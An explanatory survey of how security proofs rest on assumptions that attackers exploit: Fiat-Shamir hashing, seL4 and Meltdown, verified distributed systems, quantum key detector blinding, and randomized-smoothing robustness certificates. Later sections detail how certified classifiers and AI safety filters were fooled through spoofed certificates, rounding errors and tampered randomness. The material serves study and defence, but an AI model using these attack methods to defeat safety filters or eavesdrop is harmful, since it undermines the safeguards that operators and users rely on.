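In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) explain why the random-oracle proof does not cover this. The proof fixes the interactive protocol and the program it is about before introducing the oracle, so the program has no access to the oracle. A real hash function, however, is a small piece of code that a program can contain. Bellare and Rogaway's independence condition failed in a commercial product 32 years after they wrote it down.

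The product was Expander, made by the company Polyhedra. The researchers warned Polyhedra before posting their paper in January 2025, and the company quickly patched Expander with a modification the paper suggested. The general countermeasure is to allow only programs too simple to compute the hash. Arnon and Yogev call that highly impractical, since engineers design hash functions to be simple and proof systems to handle large programs. Their own version makes the prover solve a puzzle before computing each challenge. The puzzle takes more work than the program could do, but a verifier can check the solution quickly.

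They proved this version secure in a revised model where the program may also consult the oracle. Ordinary Fiat–Shamir is insecure in the revised model, which is a good sign that the model captures the known attacks. The proof covers only three-message protocols and does not rule out attacks that exploit the internal structure of a particular hash function. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the attack beyond GKR to proof systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, including variants of the well-known systems Spartan and Aurora. He also proved that computing the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program is an effective remedy.

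Experts disagree about the danger. Yogev told Quanta Magazine that someone could easily use the attack to steal money, and Canetti worried that an attacker could slip the necessary code into a large program that nobody audits closely. Schneier saw no practical attack coming from it in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University was more worried in the near term about ordinary programming errors.

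Later findings support Thaler on that point. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes how six proof systems, including Expander, could accept false claims because their programmers had computed challenges before feeding all of the public claim into the hash. Even a perfect random oracle would not have prevented this. Orrù's draft specification *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (August 2026) gives detailed advice on avoiding such errors. It states its guarantee "in the random oracle model" and does not cite the 2025 attack.

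### The seL4 kernel and its list of assumptions

An operating-system kernel controls the hardware and isolates programs from one another, so a bug in it can undo every other protection on the machine. In 2009 the developers of seL4, a small kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, announced a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification describes. According to the seL4 project, such a proof rules out whole classes of programming error, including buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences and memory leaks.

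In the same paper, the developers said they had assumed the correctness of the compiler, the hardware, the cache management, the code that starts the kernel, and about 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, explains in a fuller list that the hardware assumption requires the processor to work according to its specification, within its operating conditions and without having been tampered with. The proof leaves out caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data, on the assumption that the kernel manages them correctly and that they therefore don't affect what the C program does.

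With an explicit list of assumptions, the developers knew what to work on next. On some types of processor, an automatic tool now verifies the compiled code against the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, faults may remain in the assembly code, the start-up code and the handling of caches, all of which people review by hand. The project's current summary of assumptions also lists direct memory access, which lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor.

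### Processors that leaked while working to specification

In January 2018 several research teams disclosed two flaws in modern processors, Meltdown and Spectre. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. But those instructions may have loaded data into the cache, where it stays, and a program can find out what is in the cache by timing its own memory accesses.

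Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory on most Intel processors then in use, at about 500 kilobytes a second in its discoverers' tests. Spectre made another program speculatively execute instructions that it would not have run in correct execution, and recovered that program's data from the traces this left. It affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm.

The affected processors leaked secrets while working according to their specification, as seL4's list of assumptions required, so the leaks did not quite falsify its hardware assumption. A processor's manual specifies which values each instruction produces, and these processors produced those values. The manual did not specify timing or what would be left in the cache.

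The 2009 theorem remained true because it is about what the kernel computes, but Meltdown harmed confidentiality. In 2013 the seL4 team had proved that a properly configured kernel stops information from passing between programs that are supposed to be isolated. That proof covers only the parts of the machine that appear in the model. The team had sensibly said that it excluded timing, since researchers had been extracting encryption keys through cache timing for more than a decade. Meltdown made the excluded channel far more damaging than most people had expected.

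In Meltdown, the stated condition held, but the attacker used a channel that the designers had openly left out. The attack therefore does not fit neatly into either of the first section's categories, a false assumption or an attacker outside the model.

In 2018 the developers dealt with Meltdown by changing the version of seL4 for Intel-type processors so that most of the kernel's memory is out of reach while an ordinary program runs. For timing leaks in general, the group developed a broader remedy it named time protection. The kernel gives each security domain its own portion of the shared caches, clears the processor's smaller internal memories when it switches between domains, and pads each switch so that its duration reveals nothing. In tests on Intel and Arm processors, this closed many of the leaks but not all, because software on some chips could not clear everything that affects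 timing.

The group then worked with hardware researchers who added an instruction for this purpose to an open-source processor. It also began to formalise time protection, to prove that the kernel applies it correctly. The proof assumes that the hardware lets software either divide up or clear every internal memory that affects timing, and an engineer can test whether a chip meets this assumption. It does not require knowing how long any instruction takes.

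### Bugs around verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to keep their data consistent even when messages go missing or machines crash. Bugs in these systems are hard to find by testing because they may appear only when events happen in an unusual order. This makes such systems good candidates for machine-checked proof.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems that already had proofs. They found 16 by reading and testing the code. Some of the bugs made servers crash or return wrong results to users.

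Eleven of the bugs were in the shim, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Chapar's verified code, for example, relied on the network not to deliver a message twice, but the shim used a protocol that sometimes does, which could make the data inconsistent. In Verdi, a message too large for the network to carry could crash a server.

Another three bugs were in specifications. A specification can guarantee less than its readers assume, and lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of whether a system may carry out the same request more than once. The last two bugs were in the verification tools, and one of them could cause the tools to pass an incorrect program.

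A lecture at the University of Washington, where Verdi comes from, lists the shim among the things a user has to trust, along with the proof checker, the programming language and the operating system. Fonseca and colleagues noticed that the false assumptions concerned only a small fraction of this trusted code, mostly where it meets the verified code. They built a toolkit to test that boundary, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

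The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. Faria (2017) pointed this out in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, because it had seemed misleading to quote only the bug count. The researchers had searched specifically for protocol bugs, in a study that took more than eight months. They contrasted the result with unverified distributed systems, where such bugs are well known. Jones (2017), replying under the same title, objected that this was the wrong comparison. He wanted to know which method gives the most reliable software for the same resources, and a comparison with systems that nobody had verified in any way cannot show that. The objection is fair, but it concerns efficiency and does not undermine the finding about the protocols.

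### Quantum key distribution and blinded detectors

Quantum key distribution lets two people, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key by sending single particles of light, called photons. In the best-known protocol, BB84, Alice encodes each bit in one of two ways, or bases, which she picks at random. Bob also picks a basis at random to measure each photon. Afterwards they compare bases in public and keep the bits for which their bases matched.

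An eavesdropper, Eve, cannot copy a photon. She can measure it and send Bob a replacement, but she will guess the wrong basis half the time, and Bob will then get a random bit. About a quarter of the bits that Alice and Bob keep will therefore disagree. When they compare a sample, they will see the errors and abandon the key.

Physicists call the security of these protocols "unconditional" because the proofs put no limit on Eve's computing power. The proofs still assume, among other things about the equipment, that Bob's detectors respond to single photons as quantum theory describes.

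In *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010), Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues tested the detectors in two commercial systems, Clavis2 from ID Quantique and QPN 5505 from MagiQ Technologies. Under a steady bright light, the detectors stopped responding to single photons and registered a "click" only when a pulse exceeded a certain power. This took less than a milliwatt of light in Clavis2 and less than a tenth of a milliwatt in QPN 5505.

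This gives Eve control over what Bob sees. She measures Alice's photon and sends Bob her result as a bright pulse a little above the threshold. If Bob has chosen the same basis as Eve, the whole pulse lands on one detector, which clicks. If he has chosen the other basis, the pulse splits evenly between two detectors, and neither half is strong enough to cause a click. Bob therefore records only bits that Eve already knows, and the errors that would normally reveal her never occur. Half the pulses produce no click, but Eve can easily compensate because so many photons are normally lost on the way to Bob's detectors.

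For perfect control, a pulse must be strong enough to trigger any detector at full power but too weak to trigger any at half power. Lydersen and colleagues found that one detector in Clavis2 never clicked at 647 microwatts or below and always clicked at 808 or above. The other never clicked at 697 or below and always clicked at 932 or above. Perfect control is possible if the higher "always" threshold, 932, is less than twice the lower "never" threshold (2 × 647 = 1,294). Both systems met this condition by a wide margin.

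The researchers did not build a complete eavesdropping device for either product because they thought it would add nothing to their results. By then, a complete device had worked against an experimental system over 290 metres. The weakness was not limited to these two products, since *Controlling an actively-quenched single photon detector with bright light* (2008) had covered another detector design.

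ID Quantique introduced countermeasures, and MagiQ had already discontinued its model. A natural defence is to put a power meter at Bob's entrance to raise an alarm at bright light. Lydersen and colleagues thought this would probably prevent blinding, but warned that the security proof would have to include the meter and that some control pulses might be too faint for it to detect. A group at Toshiba replied that detectors of this type resist steady bright light when operated correctly. Lydersen and two co-authors disputed this in a published comment.

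In 2012 Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed measurement-device-independent quantum key distribution, which made the argument about detectors unnecessary. Alice and Bob both send photons to a relay, which measures each pair jointly and announces how their two bits are related, but not what the bits are. If the relay cheats, errors appear when Alice and Bob compare a sample of their bits. The proof holds even if Eve controls the relay and all its detectors, so she gains nothing by blinding them.

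The design is harder to build and usually slower because photons from both sides have to arrive together, although by 2016 an experiment had reached 404 kilometres of optical fibre. The proof still assumes that Alice's and Bob's light sources emit what they are supposed to, and researchers have since shown attacks on the sources.

### What writing an assumption down achieved

The most useful written assumptions named a particular component. The seL4 team could take the compiler off its list because the list named it, and anyone testing Verdi knew to start with the shim. Naming a component helps people know where to look, but it doesn't make the component work, as the eleven shim bugs show.

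Other assumptions were written in a form that nobody could check. Bellare and Rogaway required independence from the hash function but didn't define it, so programmers had no test that GKR would have failed. The assumption that a processor "works according to specification" sounds much more definite, but it didn't help against Meltdown because the specification didn't cover timing. Warnings also have to reach the people who build systems. The limits of the random oracle had been in the literature for decades when Rothblum found that cryptographers at one of the largest cryptocurrency organisations were unaware of them.

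The detector case came closest to relying on an unwritten assumption. Physicists knew that the proofs relied on a model of the detector, and they had already found and repaired several departures from it. But the proofs did not state the range of light intensities over which the model was accurate. This hardly matters in normal use, when Alice sends faint pulses, but it matters a great deal under attack, because Eve decides how much light to send.

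The hash function and the processor also behaved like their ideal versions under the conditions their designers had in mind, but the attacker was free to create other conditions. Experience with ordinary use is therefore little evidence of how an idealised model will hold up against inputs chosen to make it wrong, which is a reason to distrust the common defence that such models have worked well so far. Robustness certificates in machine learning contain idealisations too, and attackers have exploited rounding errors and weak random numbers in the software that computes them.

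## How randomized smoothing produces a certificate

Nobody has a practical way to find every small change to an input that would change a large neural network's answer. Randomized smoothing instead certifies a different system built from the network, called the smoothed model. The smoothed model adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the original network (the base model) label each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the input may flip the base model's answer on any single copy. However, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a change cannot shift the whole distribution of noisy copies much, so it cannot change the vote much either.

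Lecuyer and co-authors first used this idea to prove robustness, with tools from the mathematics of data privacy. Li and co-authors then strengthened their guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest guarantee that the vote alone can support. Its theorem assumes nothing about the base model, so the model can have any size or design.

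### From noisy copies to a radius

To certify one image, the procedure of Cohen and colleagues works as follows:

1. The software makes copies of the image and adds a random amount to every number in every copy. It draws these amounts from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ (sigma), so about two-thirds of them lie between −σ and σ.
2. The base model labels a small batch of copies, 100 in the main experiments. The most common label becomes the candidate.
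3. The base model labels a larger, fresh batch, 100,000 in the main experiments, and the software counts the votes for the candidate. Using the first batch again would tend to overstate the candidate's share, because the candidate won that batch.
4. From this count the software computes p, a lower confidence bound on the share of votes the candidate would get from infinitely many copies.
5. If p is above one half, the software returns the candidate label and a certified radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), in L2 distance. Otherwise it abstains.

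The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. In a colour image 224 pixels square, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 length of about 194, while the certified radius is typically around 1. Ordinary image classifiers are never trained on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base models on noisy images. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a denoising model in front of an existing safety filter, so the base model is the denoiser and the filter together.

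### Why the vote cannot change within the radius

Suppose an attacker moves the image a distance d. The noisy copies of the original form a cloud centred on it, and the noisy copies of the altered image form an identical cloud a distance d away. The defender knows that the base model gives the winning label, A, to at least a share p of the first cloud, and must work out how small A's share of the second cloud could be.

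Because the theorem assumes nothing about the base model, it has to allow for the worst model that fits the known share. The noisy images that this model labels A make up a share p of the first cloud but as little as possible of the second. We can build it by labeling images A, starting with those most common in the first cloud relative to the second, until the share reaches p. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other choice does better. They were studying how to tell which of two distributions a sample came from, which is mathematically the same problem.

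With Gaussian noise, the relative likelihood of an image in the two clouds depends only on its position along the line from the original image to the altered one, which reduces the problem from 150,528 dimensions to one. The worst model therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to that line and gives label A to everything on the original's side.

The bell curve determines where the boundary lies. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a distance, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. For A to have a share p of the first cloud, the boundary must lie a distance σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image.

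The centre of the second cloud is a distance d along the same line. While it stays on A's side of the boundary, more than half of the second cloud is on that side too, and A still wins the vote. The centre reaches the boundary when d equals σ × Φ⁻¹(p), which is therefore the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, the radius is about 0.5. For any smaller or larger change, A keeps at least this share of the vote:

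Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

When there are more than two labels, the simplest approach is to treat all the labels except the winner as one, with a combined share of at most 1 − p. Cohen and colleagues also give a formula that yields a larger radius when the runner-up's share is smaller than that. They didn't use it in their experiments because a single runner-up usually got most of the votes that didn't go to the winner.

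Cohen and colleagues proved that p alone can never justify a larger radius, because a worst-case model would produce the same votes and change its answer just beyond R. Real networks are unlikely to be the worst case, so a smoothed model may well resist changes larger than its certificate covers. In one constructed example, the smoothed model gives the same answer for every input, yet the certified radius at one input can be arbitrarily close to zero.

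### Sampling error in numbers

The software can only estimate the winner's share from a finite number of votes, so it uses a standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to find the lowest plausible true share, p. With an error rate of 0.001, p is the share that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one with probability 0.001. When all n votes agree, pⁿ = 0.001, so p is 0.9993 for 10,000 votes.

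These are the results for σ = 0.5 and an error rate of 0.001:

| Votes for the winner | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 0.911 | 0.67 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 9,900 of 10,000 | 0.9865 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

The winner took 99% of the votes in both the first and the third row. If its true share were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.16 in both rows. Allowing for sampling error subtracts almost half of that radius with 100 votes, but only about 0.05 with 10,000.

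The certified radius is largest when every copy gets the same label, but even then the number of copies limits it. With 10,000 copies, σ = 0.5 and an error rate of one in a thousand, no image can have a certified radius above 1.60, even if the base model gives the same label to every possible picture. Using ten times as many copies raises this limit only to 1.91. Tightening the error rate to one in a million lowers the limit for 10,000 copies only slightly, to about 1.50.

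The error rate applies to each certificate separately. Someone who certifies 1,000 images at a rate of 0.001 should allow for about one radius that is too large.

A radius of 1.11 is visually small. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a colour image 224 pixels square, each colour value can change by about 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level scale of image files. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of about 1.7, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

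### The choice of noise level

For a given winner's share, R is proportional to σ, so more noise gives a larger radius. But more noise also hides more of the picture, so the base model makes more mistakes and the winner's share falls. Cohen and colleagues measured the combined effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using 500 test images and 100,000 noisy copies of each. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly with at least the given radius. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is ordinary accuracy.

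| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the ceiling on the radius. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, for example, no photograph can be certified at radius 2.0, however good the base model is. The rest of the table shows that greater robustness comes with lower accuracy. To certify any photographs at radius 2.0, the designer has to accept a model that classifies fewer than half of the unaltered ones correctly.

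### Abstention and running time

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Larger base models take longer. Delattre and colleagues use a vision-language model as their safety filter, so even on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, they needed about 156 seconds for just 10,000 noisy copies of one image.

An operator who wants the smoothed model's answer without a radius can use fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds. The software abstains if the leading label's margin is too small to identify the true winner with confidence. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of test images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

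Attackers can exploit abstention without contradicting the certificate. The certificate guarantees that the true winner stays the same within the radius, but its lead may be tiny near the edge. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could push an image into this region and make the software abstain most of the time. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. If a safety filter lets undecided inputs through, forcing it to abstain works as well for the attacker as forcing a wrong answer.

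### Lowering the decision threshold

A majority vote treats all mistakes alike. The designer of a safety filter may consider a missed harmful input much worse than a false alarm, and so have the smoothed filter answer "unsafe" whenever the share of unsafe votes exceeds some lower threshold, τ (tau). The certificate then has to guarantee only that the share stays above τ, not above one half. Delattre and colleagues give the resulting radius:

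R = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

At τ = 0.5 the last term is zero, so the formula is the same as before. Below 0.5 the term is negative, and subtracting it makes the radius larger.

Lowering τ can greatly increase the certified radius without changing the base model or the noise. If a filter labels half of an input's noisy copies unsafe (p = 0.5) and σ = 1, its certified radius is 0 at τ = 0.5 and 3.91 at τ = 0.000046, the value Delattre and colleagues used.

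This threshold can cause false alarms, because the smoothed filter classifies an input as unsafe if the base model flags more than about one in 21,700 of its noisy copies. A harmless image therefore passes only if the base model almost never wrongly flags heavily distorted versions of it. To be 99% confident that an image's flag rate is below the threshold, the operator would need about 100,000 noisy copies without a single flag.

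The threshold comes from *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), which smooths over words instead of pixels. They chose the threshold by calibrating their filters on harmless prompts, and they caution that this calibration is not an independent estimate of the false alarm rate. In a sensitivity test, raising the threshold to 0.1 cut the filters' average certified radius to zero.

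Delattre and colleagues call the threshold conservative, which is fair because the filter errs towards flagging. They also argue that certification at this threshold requires a base model that is highly confident in its "unsafe" label, but their own formula doesn't support this. With σ = 1, a base model that flags only one noisy copy in a hundred still gets a radius of about 1.6. A large radius at a very low threshold may therefore be due much more to the threshold than to the base model, and such a radius is hard to judge without the false-alarm rate on harmless inputs.

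### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof relies on conditions that a user has to check separately, and attackers have found ways to exploit some of them:

- **Exact arithmetic.** The proof treats images and noise as real numbers of unlimited precision, but computers round them.
- **True randomness.** The noise must follow the Gaussian distribution, and each copy must get its own independent noise. Software normally uses a pseudorandom generator, which only imitates this.
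- **Deployment of the smoothed model.** The certificate does not apply to the base model. An operator who certifies a filter with 10,000 votes per image, then saves time by running the base model once on each incoming image, has no guarantee. A certificate also lapses if the operator changes the base model, the denoiser, σ or τ.
- **A correct label on the reference input.** *Position* gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same label 75% of the time. With σ = 0.5, every image would get a radius of about 0.34, whether the label was right or wrong.

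The last condition is easy to meet on a test set, where people have already labelled the images. In use, an attacker may have altered the image before the filter receives it. If the received image has a certified radius of 1.11 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the alteration did not change the smoothed model's label. But the defender has to know the limit on the attacker's changes to draw this conclusion.

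### Bound propagation, the deterministic alternative

Some methods produce certificates without random votes or a chance of sampling error. The best known, bound propagation, starts with the range each pixel value could take after an attack and works out the range of possible outputs for each layer of the network in turn. If the lowest possible final score for the winning label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no attack within the limit can change the answer.

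The ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose the network subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from itself. The answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it ignores that the two numbers are the same. Over many layers, this extra width can build up until the ranges for different labels overlap and the method certifies nothing. Designers can limit this by training the network to keep its ranges narrow, or by using tighter but slower approximations.

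According to *Position*, bound propagation also takes more time and graphics memory as the model gets larger, and it works only with certain network designs. Randomized smoothing needs only enough memory to run the model, and an operator can divide the noisy copies among many processors. Seferis and colleagues report that most formal verification methods still work only on models much smaller than those in practical use.

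## How certified image classifiers were fooled

A certified image classifier can still give a wrong answer. In most published cases the certificate was true, but either the attacker had changed the image by more than the certified radius or the certified label was already wrong. In a few cases the certificate itself was false because of rounding errors or bad random numbers. Most of these results predate 2025, and researchers have since repaired some of the weaknesses and extended some of the attacks.

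### Changing the measure of distance

Randomized smoothing usually certifies a radius in L2 distance, but an attacker can choose changes that are small in some other measure. *Position* includes a theorem for working out how much of the guarantee is left. L2 and L-infinity belong to a family called the Lp distances: raise the size of each individual change to the power p, add up the results and take the pth root. With p = 2 this is the straight-line distance, and as p grows it approaches the largest single change. Suppose an image consists of d numbers and has a certified radius r in Lp distance. In Lq distance, the certificate then covers changes up to

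r × min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1)

Beyond that limit, adversarial examples may exist.

For a colour image 224 pixels square, d is 150,528. Converting from L2 to L-infinity means setting p to 2 and 1/q to 0, which gives a factor of 1/√150,528, or about 1/388. With a certified L2 radius of 0.5, the guarantee therefore holds when every value changes by up to about 0.0013, only a third of one grey level on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

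Image files normally store whole grey levels, so the smallest possible change to a value is one level. Changing every value by one level moves the image an L2 distance of 1.52, three times the radius. An attacker who changes values by one level each can change at most 16,256 of them, about 11% of the image, and stay within the radius.

Tests of adversarial examples often allow a change of 8/255 to every colour value in an image. A certificate covering that change would need an L2 radius of about 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, the noise would need a σ of about 3.2, which is more than three times the range from black to white. Little of the picture would remain recognisable.

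An L-infinity certificate also gives only a weak guarantee when converted to L2. If it covers L-infinity changes up to 8/255, it covers L2 changes only up to 8/255, because an attacker can leave the certified region by changing a single value by nine grey levels.

Some changes are large by all of these measures but leave the content of a picture intact. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes an early test of such changes, in which researchers generated images with altered style or fine detail and put no limit on how far these could be from the originals. In that test, a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 labelled 63.1% of clean images correctly, but only 37.8% of those with altered detail and 21.7% of those with altered style. The researchers stopped changing each image as soon as it fooled the model, so a more persistent attacker might have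 done better.

Researchers have since built certificates for other kinds of change. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) explains that a certificate against rotation, for example, limits the angle instead of the change in pixel values. Researchers have also certified classifiers of text and other sequences against a limited number of edits. But each certificate covers only the kind of change its designers chose, and according to *Position*, most of the field still works on classifiers and L2 distance.

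### Spoofed certificates

A certificate can protect a wrong label as well as a right one, so an attacker can try to get both a wrong label and a large certified radius.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) fooled certified classifiers with changes that were large in L2 distance but smooth and close to natural in colour, so that people would hardly notice them. They looked for altered images whose noisy copies nearly all received the same wrong label. In one example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.13, while the altered, wrongly labelled version had a radius of 0.24. In another, a smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook.

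They tested the attack on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square in ten categories. The table shows the average certified radius before and after the attack:

| Images | Noise σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
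| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the spoofed radii were larger on average across their models and noise levels. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the spoofed radii were clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels. That may be partly because they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet photograph, to save computing time.

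These results are consistent with the certificates. If the original image has a correct label certified to radius R₁ and the altered image has a wrong label certified to radius R₂, no image can lie within both radii, because it would need two labels. The two images must therefore be at least R₁ + R₂ apart. With the average radii for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, that is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12. Spreading this distance evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would change each value by about five grey levels, which is hard to see.

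The attack also worked on bound propagation, which doesn't use random votes. Ghiasi and colleagues tested nine small CIFAR-10 models that other researchers had trained for certification against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. On average, these models gave a correct, certified label to 28% of unaltered images and a wrong, certified label to 33% of attacked ones.

A possible defence is to reject images with small certified radii, on the theory that adversarial examples tend to lie close to a boundary between labels. *Position* calls this a heuristic with no theoretical backing. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5 or 1.0, the defence might have caught some of the spoofed images, but with many false alarms, because the radii of attacked and unaltered images overlapped heavily. On CIFAR-10, it would have rejected more genuine images than spoofed ones.

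Defenders made smoothed classifiers stronger by training them on adversarial examples. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked one such classifier on CIFAR-10 and still obtained an average spoofed radius of 0.65, against 0.60 for unaltered images. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, concentrated their changes in particular regions of an image. They report imperceptible changes to ImageNet photographs that produced wrong labels with larger certified radii than the correct labels had. The attack also worked on DensePure, a newer defence that uses an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

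### Using certificates to find smaller changes

A certificate also helps an attacker search for adversarial examples. If it guarantees that none exist within a distance r of an image, the attacker can skip that region. Once the attacker has found an image with the wrong label, that image's own certificate shows how far they can move back towards the original while keeping the wrong label.

In *Et Tu Certifications* (2024), Cullen, Liu and colleagues used this idea to build an attack and compared it with several standard attacks on smoothed classifiers. The strongest of these was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an image in whatever direction most favours a wrong label. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the median successful change was 1.14 in L2 distance for the new attack and 2.05 for projected gradient descent. The new attack was also faster, taking about 4.5 seconds per image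 compared with 51.

That comparison makes the new attack look better than it is, because it succeeded on only 63% of the images, while projected gradient descent succeeded on 82%. The images it failed on may have needed larger changes. On CIFAR-10 the success rates were nearly equal, 91% and 92%, and the new attack's median change was about 10% smaller (0.83 compared with 0.92).

All the successful changes lay outside the certified radii, so every certificate held. On CIFAR-10, the changes were typically about 56% larger than the radius. The results also help defenders, because the nearest adversarial example must lie between the certified radius and the smallest successful attack. For a typical CIFAR-10 image in this experiment, the certified radius was therefore at least about two-thirds of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

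Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential, although the guarantee within the radius does not depend on secrecy. They advise releasing only the label, because anyone who knows σ and the vote shares can calculate the radius. An attacker who sees only labels could still train a substitute model and attack that. Cullen and colleagues leave it to others to measure how much secrecy helps.

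### Rounding errors

The proofs use real numbers, but computers round them, so the computed radius may be slightly larger than the true one. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) searched between the two radii for images that the classifier gets wrong.

One counterexample was an image of a handwritten 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The certified radius was 333.6087764918925, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. A change of size 333.6087764918924, smaller only in the thirteenth decimal place, made the classifier label the image a 0, so the certificate was false.

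A rounding error can also make the attacker's change look smaller than it is, so Jin and colleagues counted successes in two ways. The lenient count used ordinary software to measure the change, and the strict count required a guaranteed upper limit on its true size to fall within the radius. For linear classifiers with random weights, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time on the lenient count and about 5% on the strict one. The lenient rate was about 50% because rounding is about as likely to make a radius too large as too small. For linear classifiers trained on pairs of MNIST digits, the highest success rates were 23% on the lenient count and 0.16% on the strict one.

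Jin and colleagues used only the lenient count for neural networks. The bound-propagation verifier β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 attacked images, or 2.6%. Another verifier, based on a different kind of optimisation, wrongly certified 16% for an ordinarily trained network.

Jin and colleagues report success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing, even though the certificates allowed an error rate of only 0.1%. That figure is little evidence of rounding errors. It comes from noise with σ = 7, seven times the range from black to white, and only 100 noisy copies. With 10,000 copies the rate fell to 4.8%, and a rounding error in the radius would not shrink like that. They also tried 1,000 altered versions of each image, took a separate random vote on each version and counted the attack as a success if any answer changed. Votes that were nearly tied would sometimes have changed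 by chance. At σ = 1 with 10,000 copies, the attack succeeded on one image out of 2,115, which is within the allowed error rate. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the allowed error rate.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius may not be enough, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data, and it reached about 1,000 in one extreme example built by Jin and colleagues. They propose interval arithmetic instead. The software replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value, rounds the ends outwards at every step, and reports the lower end of the final range as the radius. With this repair, attacks on the random linear classifiers never succeeded on either count. The method should work for other certificates, but they demonstrated it only for linear classifiers.

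In 2022 they knew of no deployed system that used robustness certificates, so there was no known practical harm. Three years later, *Position* still described certification software as far from ready for practical use. It pointed to OpenDP, an open-source privacy project whose contributors check both code and proofs, as a model.

### Manipulated random numbers

Randomized smoothing usually relies on someone else's code or hardware for the random numbers that generate its noise. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, considered an attacker who has tampered with the random number generator. Slightly lopsided noise, for example, may miss the directions in which the classifier makes mistakes, so the winning class gets too many votes and the certified radius is too large. The attacker can also make radii too small, so that the operator wastes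 time testing extra noisy copies of the image or rejects a correct answer.

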